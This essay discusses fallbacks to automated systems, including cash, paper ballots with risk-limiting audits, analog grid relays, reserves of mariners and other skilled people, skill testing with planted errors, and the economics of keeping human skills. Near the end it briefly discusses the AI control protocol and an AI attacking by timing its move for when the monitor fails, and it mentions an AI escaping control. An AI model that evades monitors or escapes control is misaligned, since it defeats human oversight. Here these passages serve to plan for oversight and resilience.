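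Several central banks and governments now advise people to keep some cash at home. The Riksbank suggests about 1,000 kronor per adult in mixed denominations, which RTÉ reports should cover a week of essential purchases. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025) reports that authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest roughly €70 to €100 per person, or enough for about 72 hours. In Norway, 42 percent of people told Norges Bank that they had set cash aside for emergencies, and half of those had 2,000 kroner or less.

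Keeping some cash at home costs little and doesn't depend on a working cash machine, but household reserves last only days. They also depend on shops having staff and tills ready to take cash, which is why laws on accepting cash matter.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33, the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025), in *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems*, compared that day with a normal Monday three weeks earlier:

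| Type of transaction in Spain | Day of the blackout | Next day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Card payments | −55% | +9% |
| Cash withdrawals | −34% | +114% |
| Payments by Bizum, a phone app | −75% | +78% |

(The figures for the next day use a different baseline, from the previous week.)

Cash machines were nearly useless as a fallback. Fewer than 4 percent had backup power, and even those needed a working network, so people could spend only the cash they already had. Faella and Zamora-Pérez, writing for the European Central Bank, argue that cash became the only means of payment for many people who held it. They cite a survey in which 39 percent of Spaniards kept some at home.

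Cremades and colleagues, at Spain's central bank, give more importance to problems in the shops. Payment terminals generally have batteries that last a day in average use, and the central payment systems kept running. But many small shops closed because their scales, computers and invoicing had no power, and at the worst moments small retailers made over 80 percent fewer card sales than usual. Large shops with generators did much better.

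Neither article measured how many purchases people made in cash, so we can't tell from them how useful cash was during the blackout. The two accounts are compatible, because cash kept working but customers could not spend it at shops that had closed. In a power cut, a hand-written price list and a cash box might help a small grocer more than another cash machine nearby.

### Cards that work offline

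Some large Spanish shops also kept trading because their terminals could accept cards without a network. Normally a terminal sends each payment to the customer's bank for approval. In offline mode, the terminal checks that the chip is genuine and the PIN is right, and approves the payment up to a limit the bank has set on the card. It sends the payment to the bank once the connection returns. The bank cannot check the customer's balance in the meantime, so banks and shops have to agree who bears the loss if the customer doesn't have enough money.

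The Riksbank agreed with banks, shops and other companies to make offline card payments possible for food, medicine and fuel by 1 July 2026, the day the cash law took effect. Customers need a physical card and its PIN, which people who pay by phone may have forgotten. Norges Bank advises people to insert their card and type the PIN regularly, partly because this updates the backup functions stored on the chip.

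Offline cards avoid the main weakness of cash, because people use the same cards and terminals every day and there is no separate fleet of vans to fund from a few percent of payments. They are probably the better fallback when the internet connection fails, but a poor one if the cards or terminals are faulty or an attacker has altered their software. Cash protects against all of these failures. A country that wants to be able to stop trusting its payment software, and not just to survive an outage, has a reason to keep paying for cash.

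### Paper ballots and software independence

Voting officials face the problem of trust more directly, because a faulty counting machine may appear to work perfectly. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, a draft by Rivest and Wack (2006), proposed that voting systems be software-independent, meaning that a hidden fault in the software, whether accidental or deliberate, cannot undetectably change the election result.

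A machine that stores votes only in its memory does not meet the standard of software independence, because a fault could change both the votes and every report about them. If voters fill in paper ballots and a scanner counts them, officials can check the scanner's result against the paper. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) lists scanned paper ballots among the systems that meet the standard, along with some that use cryptography. It also defines a stronger version, in which officials can correct the result without rerunning the election. Paper ballots allow this too, if nobody has lost or altered them.

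Almost all American votes now have a paper record. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) estimated that 96 percent of voters in 2026 would use a ballot with a paper trail they could check. Votebeat (2025) cites an estimate of about 98 percent for the 2024 presidential election. Sherman (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that only Louisiana uses machines without a paper trail.

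Voters may not check a paper ballot even when they can. Some voters make their choices on a touchscreen, which then prints the ballot. In a mock election that Bernhard and colleagues described in 2020, researchers programmed the machines to change one choice on each printout, and fewer than 7 percent of participants told a poll worker. If a machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, even a perfect count of the paper will include the wrong vote. Ballots that voters mark with a pen avoid this problem, although some disabled voters need a machine.

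### How a small sample can check a large count

Officials can check a machine's count without recounting every ballot by running a risk-limiting audit. They draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they don't find that evidence, they count all the paper ballots by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine's result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result.

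Suppose the scanners report 60,000 votes for Ana and 40,000 for Ben, and the officials choose a risk limit of 5 percent. One method, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012, works like this:

1. The auditors start with the number 1.
2. They draw a ballot at random, record it and put it back. If it is for Ana they multiply the number by 1.2, and if it is for Ben they multiply it by 0.8. (These are the reported shares, 0.6 and 0.4, divided by one half.)
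3. They repeat this until the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit, and then confirm the result.
4. If the number stays low, they can stop sampling at any time and count everything by hand.

If the first 150 ballots include 90 for Ana and 60 for Ben, the number is 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20.5, and the audit ends. If the scanners were wrong and the vote was really a tie, each ballot drawn would be equally likely to multiply the number by 1.2 or by 0.8, so on average it would not grow. Because it starts at 1, it would then have at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If Ben had really won, the chance would be smaller.

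The work depends on how close the election was and hardly at all on how many people voted:

| Reported result | Ballots the auditors should expect to draw |
|---|---:|
| 60–40 | About 150 |
| 52–48 | About 3,800 |
| 51–49 | About 15,000 |

Colorado held the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017. The Institute for Responsive Government counts 49 states with some form of post-election audit, which may include recounting a sample by hand. Many of these audits check a fixed share of ballots or machines however close the race was, so those don't limit the risk in the same way. Every audit relies on the paper ballots being complete and well guarded. Federal law requires officials to keep ballots for 22 months, and states have procedures for tracking them.

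### Counting everything by hand

Some American politicians want to drop the scanners and count every ballot by hand, which would be slower and less accurate. Ansolabehere and colleagues (2018) compared original counts with later recounts in Wisconsin and found that scanners had, on average, made fewer errors than people counting by hand. In an experiment at Rice University, Goggin, Byrne and Gilbert (2012) found hand-counting error rates of up to 2 percent, depending on the counting method.

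How practical it is to count votes by hand depends heavily on the length of the ballot. In 2023, Mohave County in Arizona tried hand-counting 850 test ballots, each with dozens of contests. Seven people needed three days and made 46 errors. In 2020, election workers in Georgia counted about 5 million ballots by hand in under a week, but only for the presidential race. Officials had chosen a full count because the margin was so small that a sample would have had to be huge. The hand count confirmed the winner, and its total differed from the machine count by about a tenth of a percent. Workers also found several thousand ballots that some counties had failed to count.

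Paper voting therefore divides the work well between machines and people. Machines do the routine count, while people check a sample and can count one important contest in full if necessary. Election offices practise checking regularly, and they need a large temporary workforce only in the rare cases when the check fails.

### Two countries that went back

Germany and the Netherlands have gone further and returned voting to paper for good, which makes them rare examples of a permanent reversal.

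About two million Germans voted in the 2005 federal election on machines that kept no paper record of each vote. In March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the use of these machines had been unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. The court let the result stand, since it saw no sign that the machines had miscounted. It did not forbid voting machines altogether, but Germany went back to voting on paper.

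The German standard is stricter than software independence in that ordinary citizens must be able to check the count themselves. A cryptographic system might let an expert prove that the count was right, but most citizens would have to take the expert's word for it, whereas anyone can watch people sort ballots into piles. A risk-limiting audit lies between the two, because a layperson can watch the ballots being drawn but may not understand why a sample of 150 is enough.

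Most Dutch voters were using voting machines by 2006, when campaigners showed that they could tamper with the most common model. In 2008 the government decided to return to paper ballots and pencils. Polling staff then counted the ballots by hand, but officials still used software to add up the totals. The interior minister announced six weeks before the general election of March 2017 that officials would add up the totals by hand too, after reports that the software was insecure. More than 10 million people voted, and the Electoral Council declared the final result six days after the election.

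The Dutch had not kept a full paper system running while they used voting machines. They were able to rebuild one because printers, tables and boxes are easy to find, polling staff can learn the job in hours, and a Dutch voter makes only one choice in a general election. Cash would be much harder to bring back. A country that had scrapped its vaults, security vans and cash machines would have to buy them again and persuade shops to accept cash. Keeping the old system running matters most when its parts have no other use and take years to replace.

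### Analog controls for the power grid

Electricity companies have only seconds to stop a compromised computer from damaging equipment, so they can't rely on checking for errors afterwards, as election officials can by recounting paper ballots. After attackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015, local crews restored it by going to substations and working the switches by hand. US senators Angus King and Jim Risch argued that Ukraine's older, manual equipment had limited the damage, and proposed studying whether American utilities should also keep some manual equipment.

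Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in December 2019 as part of a defence bill. The act set up a two-year programme at the national laboratories to study weaknesses in the most critical equipment and test ways to isolate it, including analog devices and controls that people operate physically.

In an old electromechanical relay, which is an analog device, the current in a power line drives a small metal disc. If the current gets too high, the disc turns far enough to close a contact, which trips a breaker and cuts off the line. The relay has no software for an attacker to rewrite, and nobody can change its setting without going to the substation.

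Mechanical relays also have drawbacks. Engineers have to travel to make legitimate changes, the relays record little about what went wrong, and technicians who know them have to test and adjust their moving parts. Digital relays can detect more kinds of fault. Replacing them all would make little sense, and the law provided only for a study of the most critical systems. Under the Department of Energy's 2022 strategy, which grew out of the same law, engineers should design equipment so that a cyberattack can't cause the worst physical damage. A mechanical limit is one way to do that.

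The relay works all the time without an operator, so it protects the equipment even if everybody has forgotten how to run a substation. Restoring power by manual switching requires crews who know the site, and enough of them to reach many sites at once. A utility that buys the relays and cuts the crews still protects its equipment but loses the ability to restore power manually.

### What would play this part for AI

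These fallbacks differ in how much daily use keeps them in order:

| Fallback | Use in normal times | Who pays | What it still needs in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Daily, by a minority | Households, businesses and payment companies, in roughly similar shares | Notes in people's hands, shops able to open |
| Offline card payments | Cards daily, offline mode rarely | Banks and shops | Power, sound software in cards and terminals |
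| Paper ballots | Every election | Taxpayers | Guarded ballots, people to check them |
| Analog relays | Constant | Utilities and their customers | Maintenance |
| Manual switching | Rare, mostly stored | Utilities and their customers | Trained crews, transport |

If an AI decided claims at a benefits office, the equivalent of a paper ballot would be a record that the AI did not write and could not change, such as the claimant's original application and documents, kept in a form that clerks could read. The AI's own explanations would not be enough, because a fault that produced a wrong decision could also produce a convincing reason for it.

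Clerks could then decide a random sample of benefits claims themselves, without seeing the AI's answers. If more than 2 percent of the AI's decisions were wrong, a sample of 150 would have less than a 5 percent chance of containing no errors. But an election audit only has to establish who won, whereas each wrong benefits decision harms somebody. If the AI wrongly refused just 10 of 10,000 claims, perhaps all from one group, the sample would have only about a 14 percent chance of including any of them. Clerks may also disagree about the right decision on a claim, while people seldom disagree about how to read a ballot.

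Sampling would reveal some faults, but the office would also need a way to pay benefits without the AI. The counterpart of cash would be a route in which people handle some claims from start to finish every day, with their own forms and payment process and the legal power to decide claims themselves. The office would have to check that no step, such as reading documents or confirming identities, depended on the AI. Otherwise the route would fail in the same way as the cash service in Norway's grocery shops.

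If people normally handled 5 percent of an office's claims and AI handled the rest, those people would face twenty times their usual work on the day the AI stopped. Handling that small share without AI would keep the forms, the payment process and the legal authority in working order, and the staff who did it could teach others. The office would still have to find people to teach and decide which claims could wait until they were ready.

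## Reserves of skilled people and how large they must be

If a benefits office used AI for all but 5 percent of its claims and the AI stopped, the office would immediately need far more staff. Some could come from a skill reserve, a group of qualified people, beyond those needed for daily work, whom an organisation keeps available in case it has to take back delegated work. The reserve has to last until new people are trained, so its required size depends on how quickly it shrinks and how long training takes. Its members also have to be good enough at the task, and an organisation can't confirm that from a list of names.

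### Crews for ships that seldom sail

The US government keeps cargo ships in port, ready to carry troops and equipment in a war. Many belong to its Ready Reserve Force, which includes old steamships that must be able to leave within five days, according to gCaptain. The Maritime Administration's *Opportunities and Challenges to Increasing the Number of United States Coast Guard Credentialed Mariners* (2020), a report to Congress, counted 626 mariners looking after 63 reserve ships, or about ten per ship. In an emergency, private companies would fill the other jobs on board with mariners who work on commercial ships. In 2025, three companies that have contracts with the marine engineers' union won the job of managing 21 of the force's 51 ships, according to the union's newsletter, M.E.B.A. (2025).

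Most people in this reserve therefore have jobs elsewhere, and commercial shipping pays to keep them in practice. The arrangement is cheap, but it works only while the commercial fleet employs enough people. The Maritime Administration estimates that each time the US fleet loses a large ocean-going ship, 40 to 50 qualified mariners have to find other work. Some move to smaller vessels, where their skills may fade, and others stop working at sea.

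The government has struggled to count the people it could call on. Coast Guard records listed 33,215 mariners with credentials for ships of any size on any ocean, more than twice the estimated number who were ready to serve. Mariners can renew these credentials by taking courses or exams, without having sailed recently, and the database may also include people whose deaths nobody has reported. When the Maritime Administration examined the records of ships' masters, it found evidence of sea service within the previous 18 months for only 35 percent. The true share is probably higher because the database often lacks such records, but a planner who relied on the credentials alone would badly overestimate the reserve.

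Marine Link (2024) cites a 2017 study that estimated the active pool at 11,768 mariners. Keeping the whole reserve fleet and the commercial fleet at sea would take 13,607, leaving a shortfall of 1,839 even if everyone agreed to sail. Most mariners are free to refuse, and if one in ten of the pool did, the shortfall would be about 3,000.

The shortage matters most in a long emergency. In 2020 the Maritime Administration thought it could find enough crew to get all the ships moving, but a mobilisation lasting more than six months would also need relief crews. Keeping full crews on the ships permanently would add about 1,600 full-time posts, and the government would still depend on commercial mariners for relief.

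Recent work at sea doesn't maintain every skill. Most commercial ships now have diesel engines, so an engineer can sail all year and never run a steam plant. Ann Phillips, then head of the Maritime Administration, told Congress that few mariners had the skills the sealift fleet's older ships require and that she was not confident of finding crews for them all, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. May Not Have Enough Mariners Available to Mobilize Sealift Fleet*.

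During the 1990–91 Gulf War, three-quarters of the reserve ships missed their deadlines, mainly because of poor maintenance and trouble finding crews. *Ready Reserve Force* (1994), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the Maritime Administration had since identified and corrected the equipment faults. The crew problem has been harder to fix. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the Military Sealift Command, which runs the Navy's support ships, was short of 800 to 1,000 people every day. In May 2026, GAO wrote that the Maritime Administration was still concerned about a shortage of crew.

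The military also tests the fleet by activating ships without notice. In the largest test, in September 2019, it activated 33 ships at once. Such a test shows whether a ship's engines start and whether its manager can find a crew that week, but it can't show whether there are enough mariners for every ship, because the ships left in port aren't competing for crew.

### Obligations, hobbies and retirement

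The US Navy has partly reduced its reliance on volunteers through the Strategic Sealift Officer Program. The program keeps about 2,000 licensed officers in the Navy Reserve, and the Navy can order them to serve. But many of them already work on commercial ships, so adding the whole group to the active pool would count those officers twice. The Maritime Administration has also considered a civilian reserve that would help pay for training and credentials and arrange time at sea. In return, members would have to sail when called. This reserve would include ordinary sailors, who can't join the officers' program, and could recruit for scarce skills such as steam engineering.

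Sweden uses compulsion more broadly. In January 2024 its government revived civil duty for municipal rescue services and the electricity supply. Civil duty allows the state to require people to serve in essential civilian jobs. The government started with people who already had relevant training or experience. That produces a reserve quickly, but former firefighters and power workers age, so the state will eventually have to train new people.

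Amateur radio operators keep in practice because they enjoy it. The United States has more than 700,000 licensed amateurs, some of whom join emergency groups that rehearse relaying messages when telephone networks fail. A licence is weak evidence of readiness because it lasts ten years and holders can renew it without another test. The government also dropped the Morse code requirement in 2007. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, the national amateur radio association sent about two dozen operators. They were useful, but few hobbyists can leave home for weeks at short notice.

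Retired staff need no initial training, as Norsk Hydro found when it called some of them in after being hit by a cyberattack. In March 2020 Britain's medical regulator gave temporary registration to nearly 12,000 doctors who had left its register within the previous three years. The three-year limit served as a rough test of recent practice. Many of these doctors never went back to work, partly because hospitals had no quick way to place them. An employer that relies on retirees should arrange their pay, insurance and computer access before an emergency, and invite them to its drills.

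### How many people to hold

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives a formula for the smallest reserve that will last until new training takes effect. Suppose an organisation needs capability K\* throughout an emergency. A share q of its capability survives from one period to the next, and training that starts when the emergency begins first counts L periods later. The organisation then needs a starting stock of at least:

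K\* ÷ q^(L−1)

In the paper's example, 90 percent of capability survives each period, and training takes four periods to add to it. The organisation must therefore rely on its existing capability for four periods, with three rounds of loss between them. To still have K\* in the fourth period, it must start with K\* ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372 K\*.

If the emergency requires 100 qualified people, an organisation that starts with exactly 100 will have 90, then 81, then 73. One that starts with 137 will still have about 100 in the fourth period. A period can be a month or a year, as long as q and L use the same unit. The 10 percent loss is hypothetical, and small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal when training is slow:

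| Share surviving each period | Reserve for 100 people, training counts after 4 periods | After 8 periods |
|---|---:|---:|
| 95% | 117 | 143 |
| 90% | 137 | 209 |
| 80% | 195 | 477 |

A reserve of 137 is also only enough on average. If each person independently has a 90 percent chance of remaining available each period, the reserve will fall below 100 nearly half the time. The organisation would need about 150 people to be 95 percent sure of having 100. If one person in five can't or won't come when called, it also has to divide by 0.8, which raises the original 137 to about 171.

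Trainees who were already in the pipeline before the emergency reduce the requirement. If ten new people qualify in each of the second, third and fourth periods, they exactly replace the ten who drop out, and a starting reserve of 100 is enough. The timing matters as well as the number:

- If 20 trainees qualify in the second period, the organisation needs about 115 people at the start. Some of the 20 will themselves have dropped out by the fourth period.
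- If the same 20 qualify in the fourth period, it needs about 124, because the original reserve has to get through the third period without them.

An organisation should count trainees in its reserve only if their course will continue during the emergency. The course may stop, because the instructors are usually the first experts anyone calls.

The reserve can be smaller if people regain skill by doing the work, or if the emergency ends before newly trained people could have helped. It can be zero if the organisation can safely postpone the work or has another adequate check. The formula is most useful where the work can't wait and the loss rate is known, but few organisations have measured their loss rate.

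### Testing people with planted errors

Restating the formula as a number of people assumes that everyone who remains is as skilled as before. But skill may fade in all of them at once, and extra people are then a poor substitute for skill, because ten reviewers who can't recognise an error may all miss it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* therefore measures reviewers' capability by how well they tell bad work from good.

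Real errors are often too rare to test whether reviewers can catch them, so the organisation plants known ones. It inserts errors of the kind it wants people to catch into some verified cases and mixes these with sound ones. The reviewers then check the whole set without their usual tool. The organisation records the share of faulty cases they catch (hits) and the share of sound cases they wrongly flag (false alarms). Hits alone would be misleading, because a reviewer who flags every case catches every error.

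The two shares combine into a measure called the sensitivity index, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 5 percent becomes −1.645. A person who flags good and bad cases equally often has a d′ of 0.

Suppose reviewers check 100 faulty and 100 sound software changes without the tool. They catch 50 of the faulty ones and wrongly flag 5 of the sound ones:

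1. Their d′ is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645.
2. The square of d′ is 2.71. The method uses squares because independent sources of evidence then simply add up.
3. People without the specialist training score 0.25 on the same squared scale. Subtracting that leaves 2.46, the capability that training and practice have added.
4. With the tool, the reviewers catch about 91 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Their squared score is 8.96, so the tool contributes 6.25.

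To catch 90 percent without the tool, the reviewers would need a d′ of 2.926. The square of that is 8.56, and subtracting the 0.25 leaves 8.31. The reviewers have less than a third of that, although anyone who watched them work with the tool would have thought they were excellent.

The reserve formula also applies to this score. If reviewers lose 10 percent of their capability each period and must still catch 90 percent of errors in the fourth, they have to start with a score of 11.40 (1.372 × 8.31), at which they would catch about 96 percent. A team that only just meets the standard when the tool fails will soon fall below it.

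An organisation can estimate the loss rate by retesting people after they have had little practice. If a score of 2.46 falls to 1.79 over three periods, 73 percent remains, which means about 90 percent is retained each period. But a single test is too imprecise to measure this reliably. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of the squared score is about 0.8, so a true capability of 2.46 could easily come out as 1.7 or 3.3. Adding sound cases helps most, because most of the uncertainty comes from them when the false-alarm rate is low. Measuring a gradual decline requires long intervals between tests or results pooled from many people.

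The same cases can test the tool by itself. If its score falls on new cases from current work, it has begun to fail, perhaps because the work has changed, even if no one has announced an outage. But planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. They also have to resemble real mistakes, because a reviewer who spots a crude planted fault might still miss the subtle kind that an experienced programmer would make.

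### Accepting more false alarms

Reviewers who can't improve quickly can become more cautious instead. Those in the example catch 50 percent of errors when they wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work, and 78.9 percent when they accept flagging 20 percent. Their d′ is the same in both cases, and only their threshold for raising an alarm has moved. The extra caution lowers the capability that a given target requires:

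| Errors to catch without the tool | Capability needed at 5% false alarms | At 20% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 8.31 | 4.26 |
| 99% | 15.5 | 9.8 |

For a 90 percent target, the more cautious policy needs only about half the skill, but somebody has to deal with the false alarms. Suppose a company makes 1,000 software changes a week, of which 20 contain an error. Switching to the cautious policy catches about six more errors, but raises the number of sound changes that reviewers hold up from 49 to 196. A hospital could accept that many false alarms for a drug that might kill a patient, but a company could not sustain them for long if each took an engineer half a day to clear.

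The last row of the table matters for AI that might be working against its users. In a protocol called AI control, a weaker but trusted model picks out suspicious outputs for people to audit. The protocol's designers have assumed that an audit always finds an attack. If auditors lose skill, the protocol becomes less safe even if its budget and monitor stay the same. An attacker may need only one success, so auditors have to catch close to 100 percent of attacks, and catching 99 percent takes more than six times the capability of the reviewers in the example. A system could also time its attack for when the monitor fails, but a reserve that meets the standard on every date removes that advantage. Such a reserve doesn't protect against kinds of error that the tests left out, or against more attempts than people can inspect.

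### A reserve for work delegated to AI

*Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities* proposes a standing reserve, the Strategic Human Capacity Reserve, meant to let a society keep power over critical systems in relation to advanced AI. The paper treats the reserve as a direction for research with three parts: threat modelling, skill measurement and policy development.

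Threat modelling means deciding which emergencies the reserve is for. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes one of the hardest, in which authorities restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system that has escaped control. Society then has to withstand the harm from the shutdown itself. The public does not know how far existing plans would still work during a nationwide loss of infrastructure. In such an emergency, every hospital and power company might call for experts in the same week, and the experts might have to work without cloud computing or mobile phones. A reserve planned for one company's outage would be far too small, and its members would probably have practised with the wrong equipment.

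The paper calls such resilience measures "highly tractable" because they don't require anyone to slow AI development or solve alignment. They may well be politically easier than either, but they can still be hard to carry out. The United States has wanted a dependable reserve of mariners since at least the Gulf War, and it still has trouble counting them, even though the job is well understood.

Measuring skill could start with planted errors for people who check work and timed exercises for people who have to do it. Each skill needs its own test, standard and measure of how fast people lose it. Electricity-grid operators, for example, would have separate scores for spotting a false sensor reading and for restoring power after a blackout.

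The obvious first recruits for a reserve are recently retired staff and people in related jobs, as in Sweden. The mariners' arrangement, in which reservists stay in practice by working elsewhere in the industry, will fail if AI takes over the same job everywhere. The state or the industry would then have to recruit people who had never done the work for a living and train them from the beginning. Members would need a binding obligation to serve when called, and the organisers would have to exclude anyone whose normal employer would need them in the same emergency, such as a technician at another hospital in the same city.

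Members would have to practise the whole task with the AI off, and some should regularly do real work so that they keep the reserve up to date on changes in equipment and rules. A grid operator might spend one week a year on a simulator and another in a control room that runs a small area by hand. The 72-hour test in *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* concerns readiness "this week", and a reserve should meet the same standard. A member who needs a two-month refresher should be counted as in training rather than as available now.

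Employers shouldn't certify their own reservists, because a failed test costs them money. A regulator or professional body could do it instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, can set the tests for reactor operators itself. The examiners also shouldn't rely on the AI under suspicion, or on another built from the same model, to write the cases and mark the answers. They would need a stock of cases that people had verified independently, and would have to replace them often enough that candidates couldn't memorize them. Where AI is better at the task than any human expert, it would be hard to find people who could verify the cases.

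## What preserved competence costs and why organisations keep too little

A skill reserve costs money every year, and in most years nobody uses it. The expense is justified only for some tasks. Even when a reserve is worth its cost to society, the managers who would have to pay for it often have sound reasons of their own not to.

### The yearly bill

Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft its reports on routine scans and wants its ten radiologists to stay able to read them unaided. Each reads without AI for three hours a week, 40 weeks a year, which makes 1,200 hours in total. With AI they would get through the same scans in 400 hours. The figures are invented, but most practice programmes have to pay these four kinds of cost:

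| Cost | Per year |
|---|---:|
| Output lost (800 extra hours at $200) | $160,000 |
| Training and tests (20 hours each) | $40,000 |
| Errors made in practice (second readings, and mistakes they miss) | $20,000 |
| Duplicate equipment that works without the AI | $30,000 |
| **Total** | **$250,000** |

If the radiologists practised on old scans, their mistakes would harm nobody, but none of the 1,200 hours would produce a report that anyone needed, so the first line would rise to $240,000.

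### Practice as insurance

The simplest way to judge such a programme is to treat it as an insurance policy:

yearly value = chance of needing the skill that year × harm the skill would avoid

Suppose the hospital expects to lose its AI for months about once in 50 years, a 2 percent chance each year. The loss would do $15 million of harm without practised radiologists and $5 million with them. Avoiding that $10 million of harm is worth $200,000 a year on average, which is less than the $250,000 the programme costs. The programme would break even if the annual chance were 2.5 percent.

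A smaller programme might still pay for itself. If the radiologists practised half as much, the bill would fall to $160,000. If they could then avoid $9 million of harm instead of $10 million, the protection would be worth $180,000. The other half of the practice would cost $90,000 and add only $20,000 of value. But to work out how much practice is worth paying for, the hospital would have to measure how fast its radiologists lose the skill.

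Comparing the cost of practice with the average loss it prevents can undervalue practice when a loss would be ruinous. Households insure against fire although premiums exceed the average payout, and a hospital that would have to close during an interruption could sensibly spend more on practice than it expects to save. The chance of an interruption is also mostly guesswork. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that an organisation can seldom tell from its own history how often rare interruptions happen. An organisation can set a fixed minimum standard without that estimate, but somebody still has to decide whether the standard is worth its cost.

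### Keeping the option to return

Shipowners face a similar choice when freight rates fall. They can scrap a ship or mothball it, paying for a small crew and maintenance so that it can sail again if rates recover. Economists analyse mothballing as an option, which is a right to do something later without an obligation to do it, and an option can be worth buying even if its owner expects never to use it.

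Suppose a company has delegated a task to an AI supplier. Within five years, there is a 10 percent chance that taking the task back would gain the company $40 million, perhaps because the supplier has become untrustworthy, and a 90 percent chance that it would lose the company $20 million. On average, taking the task back would lose $14 million, so a manager who asks only whether the company expects to want the work back will stop maintaining the skill.

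But the company wouldn't return in the bad case. In the good case, if it has kept people in practice, restarting costs $5 million and the company gains $35 million after that cost. A 10 percent chance of that gain is worth $3.5 million. If the company has lost the skill, rebuilding it costs $60 million, which is more than the $40 million it would gain by returning, so it stays with the supplier. The company should therefore pay up to $3.5 million over the five years to keep people in practice.

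Greater uncertainty makes the option more valuable. If the good case were worth $80 million and the bad case were worse by enough to keep the average the same, a company that had kept the skill would gain $75 million in the good case. One that had to rebuild it would gain $20 million. Keeping the skill would then be worth $5.5 million.

The example also shows why two companies with the same doubts about an AI system may act differently. If each would gain $30 million by taking the work back, the company whose staff have stayed in practice does so and the other doesn't. Economists use the term hysteresis when a past decision continues to shape behaviour after the reasons for it have gone. Few organisations take work back, but this is weak evidence that they are content with their systems, since some may find it too expensive to rebuild the skills they need.

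Guerra, Kort and colleagues (2018) modelled a firm that could either mothball or close for good, and found mothballing worthwhile only when the price trend and the uncertainty were large enough. By the same logic, a firm with no realistic prospect of typing its own invoices again shouldn't pay to keep the ability to do so. Skill is also harder to preserve than a ship. A company that cuts its practice budget gradually loses the ability to take the work back, but may still count on it because the same people are on the payroll.

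### How a better checker leaves weaker reviewers

A reserve can also shrink because the tools get better. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models an organisation whose reviewers look for errors alongside an automated checker. The organisation bears all the harm from missed errors and foresees that its people will lose skill, so neither selfishness nor complacency explains why the reserve shrinks.

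In the model, people and the checker each supply evidence about whether a piece of work is faulty, and extra evidence adds less when there is already plenty. By the paper's formula, a first unit of trained skill raises the share of errors caught from 13 to 30 percent when there is no checker. It adds about 11 percentage points alongside the weakest checker in the model, and only about a quarter of a point alongside the strongest. An organisation with an excellent checker therefore gets almost nothing from its reviewers' skill on ordinary days. It keeps the skill mainly for interruptions, and a working period has only a 3 percent chance of being followed by one.

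The simulation compares three organisations after a long spell without interruptions:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model with chosen parameters and are not measured failure rates. The column for the first failure shows the gap at its worst. The gap then closes quickly because, in the model, new training takes effect in the next period. In a real organisation with a long lead time, the gap would last longer.

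The strongest checker is still the best of the three on average. Across all periods, the organisation using it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation using the weakest. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent. The strongest checker is therefore a good choice for an organisation that wants the fewest errors overall, but not for one that has promised to cope without its checker.

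The result depends on people and the checker being substitutes while the checker works. If skill mattered only when the checker failed, improving the checker's performance on ordinary days would not by itself reduce the value of skill. Some tools make an expert more useful, for example by finding patterns that only an expert can interpret. When false alarms must stay below a very strict limit of about 2.3 percent or less, people and the checker can also reinforce each other if together they catch fewer than half of the errors. A better checker still reduces the incentive to keep skill if it already catches at least half of the errors without trained reviewers.

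A guaranteed minimum of human skill would raise costs only for the organisation with the strongest checker. Suppose every organisation had to be able to catch half of all errors at any moment without its checker. The two with weaker checkers already keep enough skill to do this. The one with the strongest would see its cost rise by about 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807 in the model's units, which is still well below the 1.203 for the organisation with the middle checker. The increase equals about a fifth of what an organisation saves by moving from the middle checker to the strongest.

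### Choosing to lose skill

People can also knowingly let their own skill decline. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model a worker who learns by working unaided and forgets by relying on AI. Whoever decides how much AI to use knows this and weighs current output against future skill.

With the values used for one of their graphs, which assume a moderately useful tool, the best policy is to give AI an eighth of the work. Output rises by 11 percent at once. As skill erodes, output drops below its original level after about seven years and settles 1.6 percent lower. Somebody who discounts the future by 10 percent a year would still choose this path, even if warned about skill decay, because the early gains outweigh the permanent loss.

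It is hard to object when workers make that choice for themselves, but it becomes a problem when someone else makes it for them. In another of Caosun and Aral's illustrations, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26 percent, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 percent. The worker ends up with 75 percent of their potential skill instead of 86 percent. Caosun and Aral call it an augmentation trap when the worker is worse off over a lifetime than if the firm had never adopted AI.

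*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole organisations. In its model, a manager's savings from AI are more than ten times the measurable cost of lost capability in any firm without apprenticeships. The rest of the cost appears in no account the manager sees, so the manager isn't making a mistake. Hospital staff interviewed for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) gave an example from practice. When colleagues raised the loss of skill, an administrator answered, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

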